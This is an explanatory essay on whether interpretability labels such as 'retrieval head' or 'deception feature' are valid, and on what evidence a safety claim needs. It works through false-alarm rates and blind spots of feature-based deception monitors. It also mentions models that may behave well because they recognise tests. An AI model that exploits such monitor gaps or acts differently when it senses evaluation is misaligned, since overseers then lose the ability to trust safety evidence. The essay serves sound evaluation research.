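| Knowledge and hallucination neurons | Partly for hallucination, untested for knowledge | Untested | No: grammar and low confidence remain possible | Yes for a fact's probability, no for hallucination | Mixed for hallucination, little tested for knowledge |
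| Neurons described by a language model | Untested | No, among high scorers | Often not: descriptions are too broad | Mostly no better than random neurons | Partly: average F1 of 0.56 |
| SAE features | No, if researchers retrain the SAE | Yes for a few hand-tested features | Often not: many features share a description | Mixed: depends on layer and strength | Firing can hold while effects weaken |
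| Anthropic's test-awareness features | Untested | Partly: prompt-pair directions have similar effects | No: fiction and suspicion remain possible | Partly: some misconduct, none with ten random features | Partly: one feature had effects in longer audits |

No label has a clear yes on every question. Induction heads and name movers come closest, partly because researchers have tested them in more ways than the others. The results are weakest on separation from rivals. Most studies check that a score detects the function it is named for, but few check whether it also detects other things.

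A better score can make a label more accurate. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks heads by how strongly their output favours the answer's tokens, rather than where they attend. Removing the selected heads left the model's arithmetic and its recall of facts from training at normal levels. The new score also found heads that retrieve an answer without copying its wording, while the original retrieval score misses them.

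Some competing labels are hard to separate because the same component can fit each one at different stages of training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. This may be one reason the two scores still correlate in fully trained models.

### Repeatable scores that select different heads

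Kadir and Sonntag's scores for image heads were highly repeatable, but reading attention from a different token replaced about half of the heads. One ablation ranking for copying in GPT-2 small was also highly repeatable, but none of its top five heads were among the five with the highest attention scores.

Polysemanticity can produce this pattern. Suppose half the variance in an attention score comes from retrieval and half from an unrelated job that the heads do on the same prompts, such as tracking the question's format. Half the variance in a second score also comes from retrieval, but the rest comes from a different job. With almost no random error, each score would correlate at nearly 1 with a repeat measurement of itself, but the two scores would correlate with each other at only 0.5. Running more prompts would not raise that correlation, because the other jobs are as stable as retrieval.

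Results can also agree across two halves of a dataset but fail under distribution shift, because both halves contain the same kinds of input. A researcher who tested retrieval only in English could find the same attention heads every time and still miss many that matter in Swahili.

How much the labels disagree also varies with the model and the number of top-ranked heads compared. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the two published labels for image heads shared 2 of their top 20 heads. In seven other models, Kadir and Sonntag found that the two labels shared between 25 and 86 of their top 100.

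Scores may also disagree because each covers only part of the function. Prefix matching, for example, does not measure what an induction head writes. When *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) used prefix matching in place of a score for the whole head, its method became worse at finding the training examples that promote induction. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that some artificial training data led to low prefix-matching scores but high scores on other measures of induction, and does not establish why.

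### Group effects without fixed members

Masking a set of retrieval heads can destroy recall even when another detector would have chosen a rather different set. Other findings about the group can also hold across detectors. Bayram compared the size of the weights that form attention queries in labelled heads and in other heads. With both detectors, these weights were smaller in Qwen's retrieval heads than in its other heads, and larger in OLMo-2's.

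If many components each do a little retrieval alongside other work, removing enough of them will stop retrieval, whichever ones the researcher picks. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured this kind of interchangeability within groups of neurons. The study started from a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, in which removing 18 neurons made a model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, while removing 18 random neurons did not.

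Yavuz wrote similar riddles for three smaller models. Each riddle required an intermediate step, such as working out that the film's main character is Simba. For each riddle that a model could solve, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with their values from a simpler question that asked only for the intermediate answer. The model then preferred the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

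A set of twelve neurons has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. In the 28 successful cases, the smallest subset that changed the preference contained between one and eight neurons. In 17 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference, so no single neuron was necessary. Yavuz identified these subsets from the logits and did not check what the models would have written.

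The groups also worked on rephrased versions of the same riddle, but much less well on other riddles. A researcher who called one of these groups "intermediate-answer neurons" would be applying the label to inputs where it mostly fails. Distribution shift therefore limits labels on groups as well as on single components.

Makou and colleagues found that circuits extracted with different words mostly did the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits produced by different but defensible choices of analysis and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. The results may be compatible, since Makou and colleagues changed the words but not the method.

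### Does a label refer to a real mechanism?

A realist takes "retrieval head" to refer to a mechanism that exists in the network whether or not a score identifies it. If two detectors return different heads, then on this view at least one of them has missed a retrieval head or included a head that isn't one, which gives researchers a reason to investigate.

The best evidence for realism is that the same kinds of component appear in separately trained models. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, measured attention to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, each trained from nine random starting points. Models of the same size developed this attention at very similar times. Larger models developed it earlier and more strongly, but the timing was similar across sizes. Trott points out that the measurement doesn't establish what the attention heads do with the information.

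Kadir and Sonntag's evidence is causal. They repeated their search in five more models and found that masking each of the 25 lists based on question or answer tokens had a larger effect than masking a random set, though they drew only one random set for each list.

The evidence may fit several mechanisms equally well, which is a problem for the realist. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if data of a given kind could determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

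The main example was a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A complete explanation must include both the part of the network that does the computation and the logical steps it takes.

They tried every way of deleting neurons and connections, and kept the 85 resulting circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value always matched the neuron's activation. The circuits had 535.8 such readings on average, or about 45,500 in total.

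Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other checks separately for "A without B" and "B without A". The researchers looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps of each algorithm. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from another input and checked whether the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so a perfect score on this causal test did not show which algorithm the network used or where in the network it was.

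The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so an explanation has few outputs to match. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only in unimportant connections. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Yavuz's separate subsets also show that at least one kind of non-uniqueness occurs in language models.

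Several explanations of the same behavior can all be true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes underspecification, in which the evidence isn't enough to choose between rival explanations, from overdetermination, in which the network has several routes that are each sufficient to produce the behavior. The backup name movers are an example of overdetermination. A realist can accept that two lists of heads both describe real mechanisms, as long as nobody presents either list as complete.

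Completeness is much harder to establish than sufficiency. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) explains that one example proves a circuit of a given size is enough for a task, but proving that no smaller circuit is enough requires ruling out every smaller one. Yavuz could do this within groups of 12 neurons, but a group of 50 has more than a quadrillion subsets to check.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions whether a network has one true decomposition, since descriptions at different levels can serve different purposes. A realist can agree that one head both performs induction and supplies a position signal. But differences in level or purpose do not explain the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail.

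### Labels as scores and labels as tools

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept such as length means no more than the operations that measure it. An operationalist likewise defines a retrieval head as any head the retrieval score selects, which avoids the question of what is really there. The advantage is a precise definition that anyone can apply. Two detectors that select different heads don't contradict each other, because they define two kinds of head.

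If a score defined what "retrieval head" means, Kadir and Sonntag's 12 scores would define 12 kinds of head, and none could be a better measure than another. Logit-contribution scoring can be said to find retrieval heads that earlier scores missed only if "retrieval" has a meaning independent of all these scores.

A pragmatist asks only whether a label helps someone predict or control the network. Someone who wants to stop a model from recalling a passphrase can use either of two lists of heads, as long as masking the heads on that list stops the recall. Méloux and colleagues discuss pragmatism as one possible response to their results. They note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" favours pragmatism and argues that it can be rigorous, because once a researcher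 has stated what an explanation is for and how to measure its errors, there is an objective answer to which explanation does best.

A component can help predict a behavior without controlling it. Hallucination neurons helped to predict wrong answers in some domains, but suppressing them did not make models more accurate. A tool can also work for reasons unrelated to its label, as when detectors built from 500 random neurons did almost as well as those built from selected ones.

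"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" alludes to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found regions of a dead fish's brain that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights: a simple classifier could use the model's activations to predict better than chance whether a film review was positive. Success on a practical task is therefore weak evidence for a label unless a random network or random components do clearly worse.

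The pragmatist's hardest problem is new inputs. Two explanations can predict a model's behaviour equally well on every tested prompt but make different predictions for the next one. A deception monitor's past success supports relying on it in untested cases only if there is some reason to think the same mechanism will be at work, so the pragmatist needs an answer to the realist's question.

### Is psychometrics the wrong model?

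Psychologists developed these methods because they couldn't observe states like anxiety directly. A researcher with access to a network can read every weight, rerun a prompt with one attention head overwritten, or retrain the network on altered data. Borrowing methods designed for indirect evidence might therefore seem unnecessary.

This objection has some force, since psychology has no equivalent of the copying test that supported the "name mover" label. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" agrees that full access and the ability to build control networks put interpretability in a better position than other sciences.

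Interventions are also measurements, and they can respond to something other than the function in the name. In another experiment, Yavuz gave a small Qwen model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions, so someone could reasonably have called these "capital-city neurons".

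Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the model's preference barely changed. The activations were nearly constant, typically varying by only 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53. The model depended on this steady signal, but there was no evidence that the signal carried information about any particular capital. Setting the neurons to zero had created a distribution shift by putting the network in a state far from any it normally reached on these questions.

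The choice of outcome measure can also mislead. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most heads other than induction heads seemed to improve in-context learning. If removing a head damages ordinary prediction, extra context can help more, so their in-context learning score can rise even though the model has become worse.

A circuit's test result also depends on which connections the experimenter leaves in place. Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, instead of only the selected ones, raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

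Even several successful interventions may not establish what a head contributes. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found five heads in a Qwen model whose removal damaged arithmetic with clock times far more than other tasks. Restoring the most important head's normal activity on the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage from ablation. These results suggest that the head signals which operation to perform, but they do not prove it.

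Quirke tested this by copying the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, as expected if the label were correct. But it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts required the same operation, so the head seemed to carry general context rather than an instruction to add. None of the heads Quirke tested this way cleanly transferred an operation, but the method may have missed some that could, since Quirke had no confirmed example of such a head.

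Access to the network still makes such disagreements easier to resolve than in psychology. When two anxiety tests disagree, the person may have changed between them, or the first test may have affected the second. Yavuz could apply both replacements to the same neurons on the same questions, then look at the activations to see why the results differed.

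## What a safety claim should have to show

Researchers with full access to a network can settle many disagreements about labels, but they still have to decide which tests a label must pass before others rely on it. Five proposals from 2026 set different requirements, and none specifies how much evidence is enough for a particular use, such as supporting a company's claim that its model is safe.

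### Claims worded above their evidence

Researchers often know that a component is linked to a behaviour without knowing whether it causes the behaviour. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims on a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, for example that activations in one layer predict whether a model will refuse a request. The middle rung is intervention, for example that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The highest is a counterfactual about a single case, for example that a certain change would have made the model refuse a prompt that had tricked it into complying.

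Evidence for a weaker claim about a component does not support a stronger one. If the component's activations predict refusals, those activations may not cause the refusals, because an earlier layer may be influencing both. If changing the activations produces more refusals, an engineer can control refusals on the tested prompts, but still doesn't know whether the activations normally cause refusals or whether the change will work against new jailbreaks.

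A researcher can test a counterfactual by rerunning the same prompt with a component altered, but has to decide what else to hold fixed. In GPT-2 small, the effect of altering the name movers depends on whether other heads are free to compensate, so a claim that the model "needs" the name movers is incomplete without that detail.

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5 per cent of 185 claims, readers could take the language to mean more than the method could show, as when a paper reports that a model "encodes" something but the method shows only that a classifier can predict it. Language models did most of the coding of the claims, and allowing some conventional phrases lowers the figure to 47.0 per cent. Joshi and colleagues stress that the figure measures the risk of misreading, not how many findings are wrong. That risk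 is high for component labels, because readers often see a name such as "deception feature" without any description of the method.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, focus on what researchers leave unstated. An activation patching result supports a claim about a circuit only if, for instance, the patch did not switch on a route that is normally idle. Lin and Liu want authors to do five things:

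- state in the abstract whether the claim is causal
- name the strategy that supports it
- list the assumptions in a numbered section
- test each main assumption, or say what finding would count against it
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed

None of the ten papers in their main audit had a section on assumptions, and eight at least partly treated a good score on some metric as causal support. They report the same absence in 30 papers coded by two people, but this adds little because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which would rarely show whether a paper had such a section. The coders' agreement on whether papers disclosed assumptions was also low, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

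Both proposals would make causal claims easier to check, but neither would guarantee that a component has the right name. A company could accurately report that suppressing a feature increased misconduct, and list every assumption, without showing whether the feature represents tests or fiction.

### Predictions fixed in advance

A researcher who tries many analyses will eventually find one that supports a label. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate to prevent this. The researcher writes down a prediction and a pass mark before generating the test data, then intervenes on the mechanism, with controls and at several strengths. Finally, the researcher tests whether the claim holds on a different kind of input, without adjusting any settings.

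Bugaud applied the procedure to small recurrent networks and rejected 13 of 15 hypotheses. Someone who tested all 15 but published only the two successes would seem to have a perfect record. The procedure is designed for claims about populations of networks, and Bugaud tested one prediction on 300 new networks. A company assessing a single large model can't test new networks, but it can test the label on scenarios that nobody used to choose it.

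Fixing predictions in advance is also practical for language models. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, recorded six predictions per model, each with a numerical pass mark, before computing any results on the held-out data. It then reported every outcome, including the failures.

### Five kinds of validity

Mechanistic Validity, the online framework behind the audit of the name-mover circuit, covers more ground than the other proposals. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* divides the evidence for a claim about a circuit as follows:

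- Construct validity: whether the name refers to a clearly defined function.
- Measurement validity: whether the scores are reliable and well above those of random components.
- Internal validity: whether experiments show that the component performs the function.
- External validity: whether the result holds beyond the conditions of the experiment.
- Interpretive validity: whether the evidence supports the explanation that researchers give.

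The measurement has to be validated before the causal experiment, because the experiment can't make up for a bad measurement. One of the framework's examples is a score for how often swapping internal states changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. A score of 0.48 is weak evidence for the hypothesis if the same test with random vectors gives 0.44.

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* grades claims on five levels, from "Proposed" to "Validated", and the weakest kind of evidence sets the level. An SAE feature that has a description but no causal test is only Proposed, however well the description scores. Most published circuits are at the next level, "Causally suggestive". *Verdicts* names induction heads as the strongest candidate for "Triangulated", which requires agreement between methods with different assumptions. That rating is reasonable for claims about copying but not for claims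 about few-shot learning, so a verdict needs to specify which claim it covers.

The framework is unsettled. *Verdicts* ranks "Triangulated" above "Mechanistically supported", while *The Five Validity Types* ranks it below. According to *The Five Validity Types*, no published paper has reached "Validated", but *Verdicts* gives that rating to a study of a tiny network trained on modular addition.

Barez and colleagues propose a similar audit in their survey, with five dimensions. They would check whether scores match the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour the components explain, and whether results hold across new random seeds and paraphrases. They would also test whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether people can use the explanation to predict the model's behaviour or fix its errors. They require random controls of the same size as the labelled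 set. Unlike Mechanistic Validity, they don't require independent methods to select the same components.

### Pass marks are conventions

Mechanistic Validity attaches numbers to many of its criteria. Its *Construct Validity* (2026) sets the pass mark for two independent methods at a Jaccard similarity of 0.5, and calls agreement strong above 0.6 and weak below 0.3. Two lists of equal length with a similarity of 0.5 share two thirds of their members. Bayram's two detectors for retrieval heads would fail in both Qwen (0.22) and OLMo (0.47), even though they agreed far more than expected by chance.

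A fixed pass mark also ignores how long the lists are. If each of two random lists contains a fraction p of a model's components, they share about p² of the components and cover 2p − p² between them, so their expected similarity is about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

For lists of 2 per cent of a model's heads, this is about 0.01. For circuits that each include two thirds of the model, it is 0.5, so random circuits of that size would pass about half the time.

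Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity* (2026) requires a reliability of at least 0.7, arguing that a less reliable score contains more noise than signal. But by the framework's own formula, noise exceeds signal only when reliability is below 0.5. A minimum of 0.7 may be sensible, but this argument doesn't justify it.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds like these may lack a theoretical basis. Even a formula without a threshold can depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the number of control behaviours. Their specificity score divides a component's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and all the controls. If the effect is 1 on the target and 0.1 on each control, the same component scores 0.91 with one control and 0.53 with nine.

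*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete or will generalise. A pass mark would have empirical support if someone showed that labels scoring above it held up on new inputs much more often than labels scoring below it. Until then, setting a pass mark is useful mainly because it makes researchers commit to a standard before they see the results.

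### Matching the evidence to the use

Messick's principle that validity depends on use also appears in the American testing standards, which define validity in terms of a test's proposed uses, as Petersen notes in *Validity* (2024). Some of the AI proposals also distinguish between uses. Joshi and colleagues accept weaker guarantees for exploration than for safety-critical deployment. Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for generating hypotheses and early triage, but not for judging whether a model is aligned or safe.

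The table below extends this idea to three uses of a component label. It combines the proposals with the evidence from the seven cases and is not a published standard.

| Requirement | Research lead | One signal in a monitor | Support for a claim that a model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | The score and the inputs behind the label | The behaviour that should raise an alarm, with borderline cases | Every form of the behaviour that the claim covers |
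| Rival functions | A list of the likeliest | False-alarm rates on inputs that fit each likely rival | Experiments that rule out each plausible rival |
| Independent methods | None | Another signal with different weaknesses | At least two methods with different assumptions, in agreement |
| Controls | Random components or mismatched descriptions | Random features and a simple text classifier on the same transcripts | Many layer-matched random sets, and equally active features with unrelated functions |
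| Held-out inputs | A few new examples | Recent real transcripts, with deception as rare as in normal use | Hundreds of independent cases, including forms absent from the labelling data, with pass marks fixed in advance |
| Retesting after further training | When someone returns to the lead | After every update | The full set of tests on the exact version released |

A lead for further research needs little evidence because a wrong one wastes only the time it takes to check. Still, someone who screens 10,000 features for a link to deception at the usual 5 per cent significance level should expect about 500 false positives if none of the features is linked to it. *High-Dimensional Statistics* suggests that statisticians develop corrections for this kind of mass screening. Without a correction, the feature with the strongest apparent link to deception may have no real one.

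Retesting matters more for the other two uses, because training can move a function to different heads without visibly changing the model's behaviour. A monitor built on the old heads might then fail without warning.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a company monitors 10,000 transcripts, of which 10 contain deception. A labelled feature is active in 90 per cent of the deceptive transcripts and 2 per cent of the honest ones. It flags 9 of the 10 deceptive transcripts and about 200 honest ones, so only about 4.3 per cent of the flagged transcripts contain deception.

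The feature would pass most tests of a detector. If its activity follows bell curves of equal width in honest and deceptive transcripts, those error rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.99, far above the threshold of 0.80 in Mechanistic Validity. The framework also sets a separate requirement for precision and recall, because AUROC can be high while precision is low.

Suppose users start writing more fiction, and this distribution shift doubles the false-alarm rate to 4 per cent. The table shows this case and one in which the feature also misses half the deception.

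| | Original rates | False alarms doubled | False alarms doubled, half of deception missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive transcripts caught | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| False alarms | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 4.3% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Deceptive transcripts among those with no alarm | 1 in 9,800 | 1 in 9,600 | 1 in 1,900 |

The original monitor could still be valuable, because reviewers would find 9 of the 10 deceptive transcripts by reading 209 instead of 10,000. They would be badly misled only if they took each alarm as proof of deception.

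A second signal could greatly improve these results if its errors were unrelated to the feature's. Suppose it has the same error rates, and reviewers read only transcripts that trigger both. About 8 deceptive transcripts and 4 honest ones would remain, so about two thirds of the alarms would be right. The company would miss about 2 of the 10 deceptive transcripts instead of 1. But if both signals responded to fiction, they would give many of the same false alarms, and combining them would help much less. This is why the table specifies a signal with different weaknesses rather than just another feature.

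### Why silence is weaker evidence

The probability that a transcript is deceptive is 0.1 per cent before monitoring. An alarm from the original monitor raises it to 4.3 per cent, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.01 per cent. A company could truthfully report that 99.99 per cent of the transcripts with no alarm were honest. But 99.9 per cent of all transcripts were honest, so a broken monitor that never raised an alarm would give a figure of 99.9 per cent.

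A monitor's silence is also harder to check than an alarm. Reviewers can read the transcript that triggered an alarm and dismiss the alarm if the feature was responding to a crime novel. To check whether the monitor was right to stay silent, they would have to read transcripts it didn't flag. If one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, they would need to read about 300,000 to find 300 naturally occurring examples, and they would have to recognise the deception without the monitor's help.

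Researchers can instead create deceptive cases on purpose. Suppose they run 300 independent cases and the feature detects all of them. If the true miss rate were m, the chance of this result would be (1 − m)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5 per cent gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If researchers test 300 cases and find no misses, they can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below about 1 per cent on inputs like those they tested. The limit would be 9.5 per cent with no misses in 30 cases, and about 1.6 per cent with one miss in 300.

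The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 300 cases were 30 rewordings of each of ten scenarios, and rewording never affected detection, the researchers would have only ten independent tests. The upper limit on the miss rate across new scenarios would then be 26 per cent. The limit also does not apply to forms of deception missing from the test set. For example, a feature that detects every invented fact in the test set could still miss every answer that misleads by leaving something out.

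Misses of this kind can also repeat. Suppose there are ten equally common forms of deception, and the feature always detects nine and never detects the tenth. Its average miss rate is 10 per cent. If misses were independent, the chance of missing three deceptive transcripts in a row would be 1 in 1,000. But the feature would miss every transcript from a model that always used the tenth form, so thousands of transcripts with no detection would be no more reassuring than one.

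Finally, a model may carry out a function without relying on the labelled component. Lin and Liu point out that an ablation can have no effect even when a representation is present, because it is spread over many components. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe's low accuracy doesn't show that a model fails to encode something, because the probe may be too simple to detect it. An inactive deception feature supports a safety claim only if researchers have shown that the model can't deceive in the relevant ways without activating it.

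### Would these standards cost too much?

The most obvious objection is that hardly anyone could afford this much testing. Barez and colleagues concede that a full evaluation may be too expensive for large studies, especially when it requires human participants. Mechanistic Validity, in its *Verdict Tier 5*, also describes a complete account of a circuit in a real model as still expensive and difficult. If every label had to meet that standard, companies would have to give up tools that already help them.

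Requiring different evidence for different uses of a label answers much of this objection. Anthropic used autoencoder descriptions only as a lead to faulty training data, and confirmed the lead by finding the faulty examples. A monitor can be useful even when most of its alarms are wrong, if people have time to review them. Lin and Liu's requirements apply only to papers that use causal language, so an engineer who reports only that a detector works would not have to meet them.

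A company needs to run the more demanding tests only when it wants a label to count as evidence of safety. Even then, good statistics can save some work. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats each experiment on a model as a sample from a larger set of possible inputs and interventions. Its guarantees still hold if researchers check results as they come in, so they can stop once the evidence is strong enough instead of fixing a large sample in advance. The hardest part to automate may be writing hundreds of different deceptive scenarios. Anthropic's suppression experiment on honeypots used 100 prompts.

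A better objection is that strict standards could favour companies that look at less. A company that publishes an imperfect white-box audit invites criticism that a company testing only behaviour avoids. But behavioural tests have the same statistical limit. If a model behaves well in 300 independent tests, researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate of misconduct on similar inputs is below about 1 per cent. It may also have behaved well because it recognised the tests. It would be unfair to demand more of interpretability than of behavioural evidence for the same claim.

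Companies can publish partial evidence without overstating it. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* recommends giving most findings a partial verdict that states what researchers have tested and what they have not. For Anthropic's audit, this would mean reporting the results of the suppression experiment and the rival explanations it left open. Anthropic's system card already included much of this information, so this would have taken little extra work.

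A lack of standards can also keep useful tools from being used. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that interpretability findings remain underused in areas such as medical AI because the people responsible can't certify that the findings are valid. A hospital that can't tell which labels have been well tested has good reason not to use any of them.
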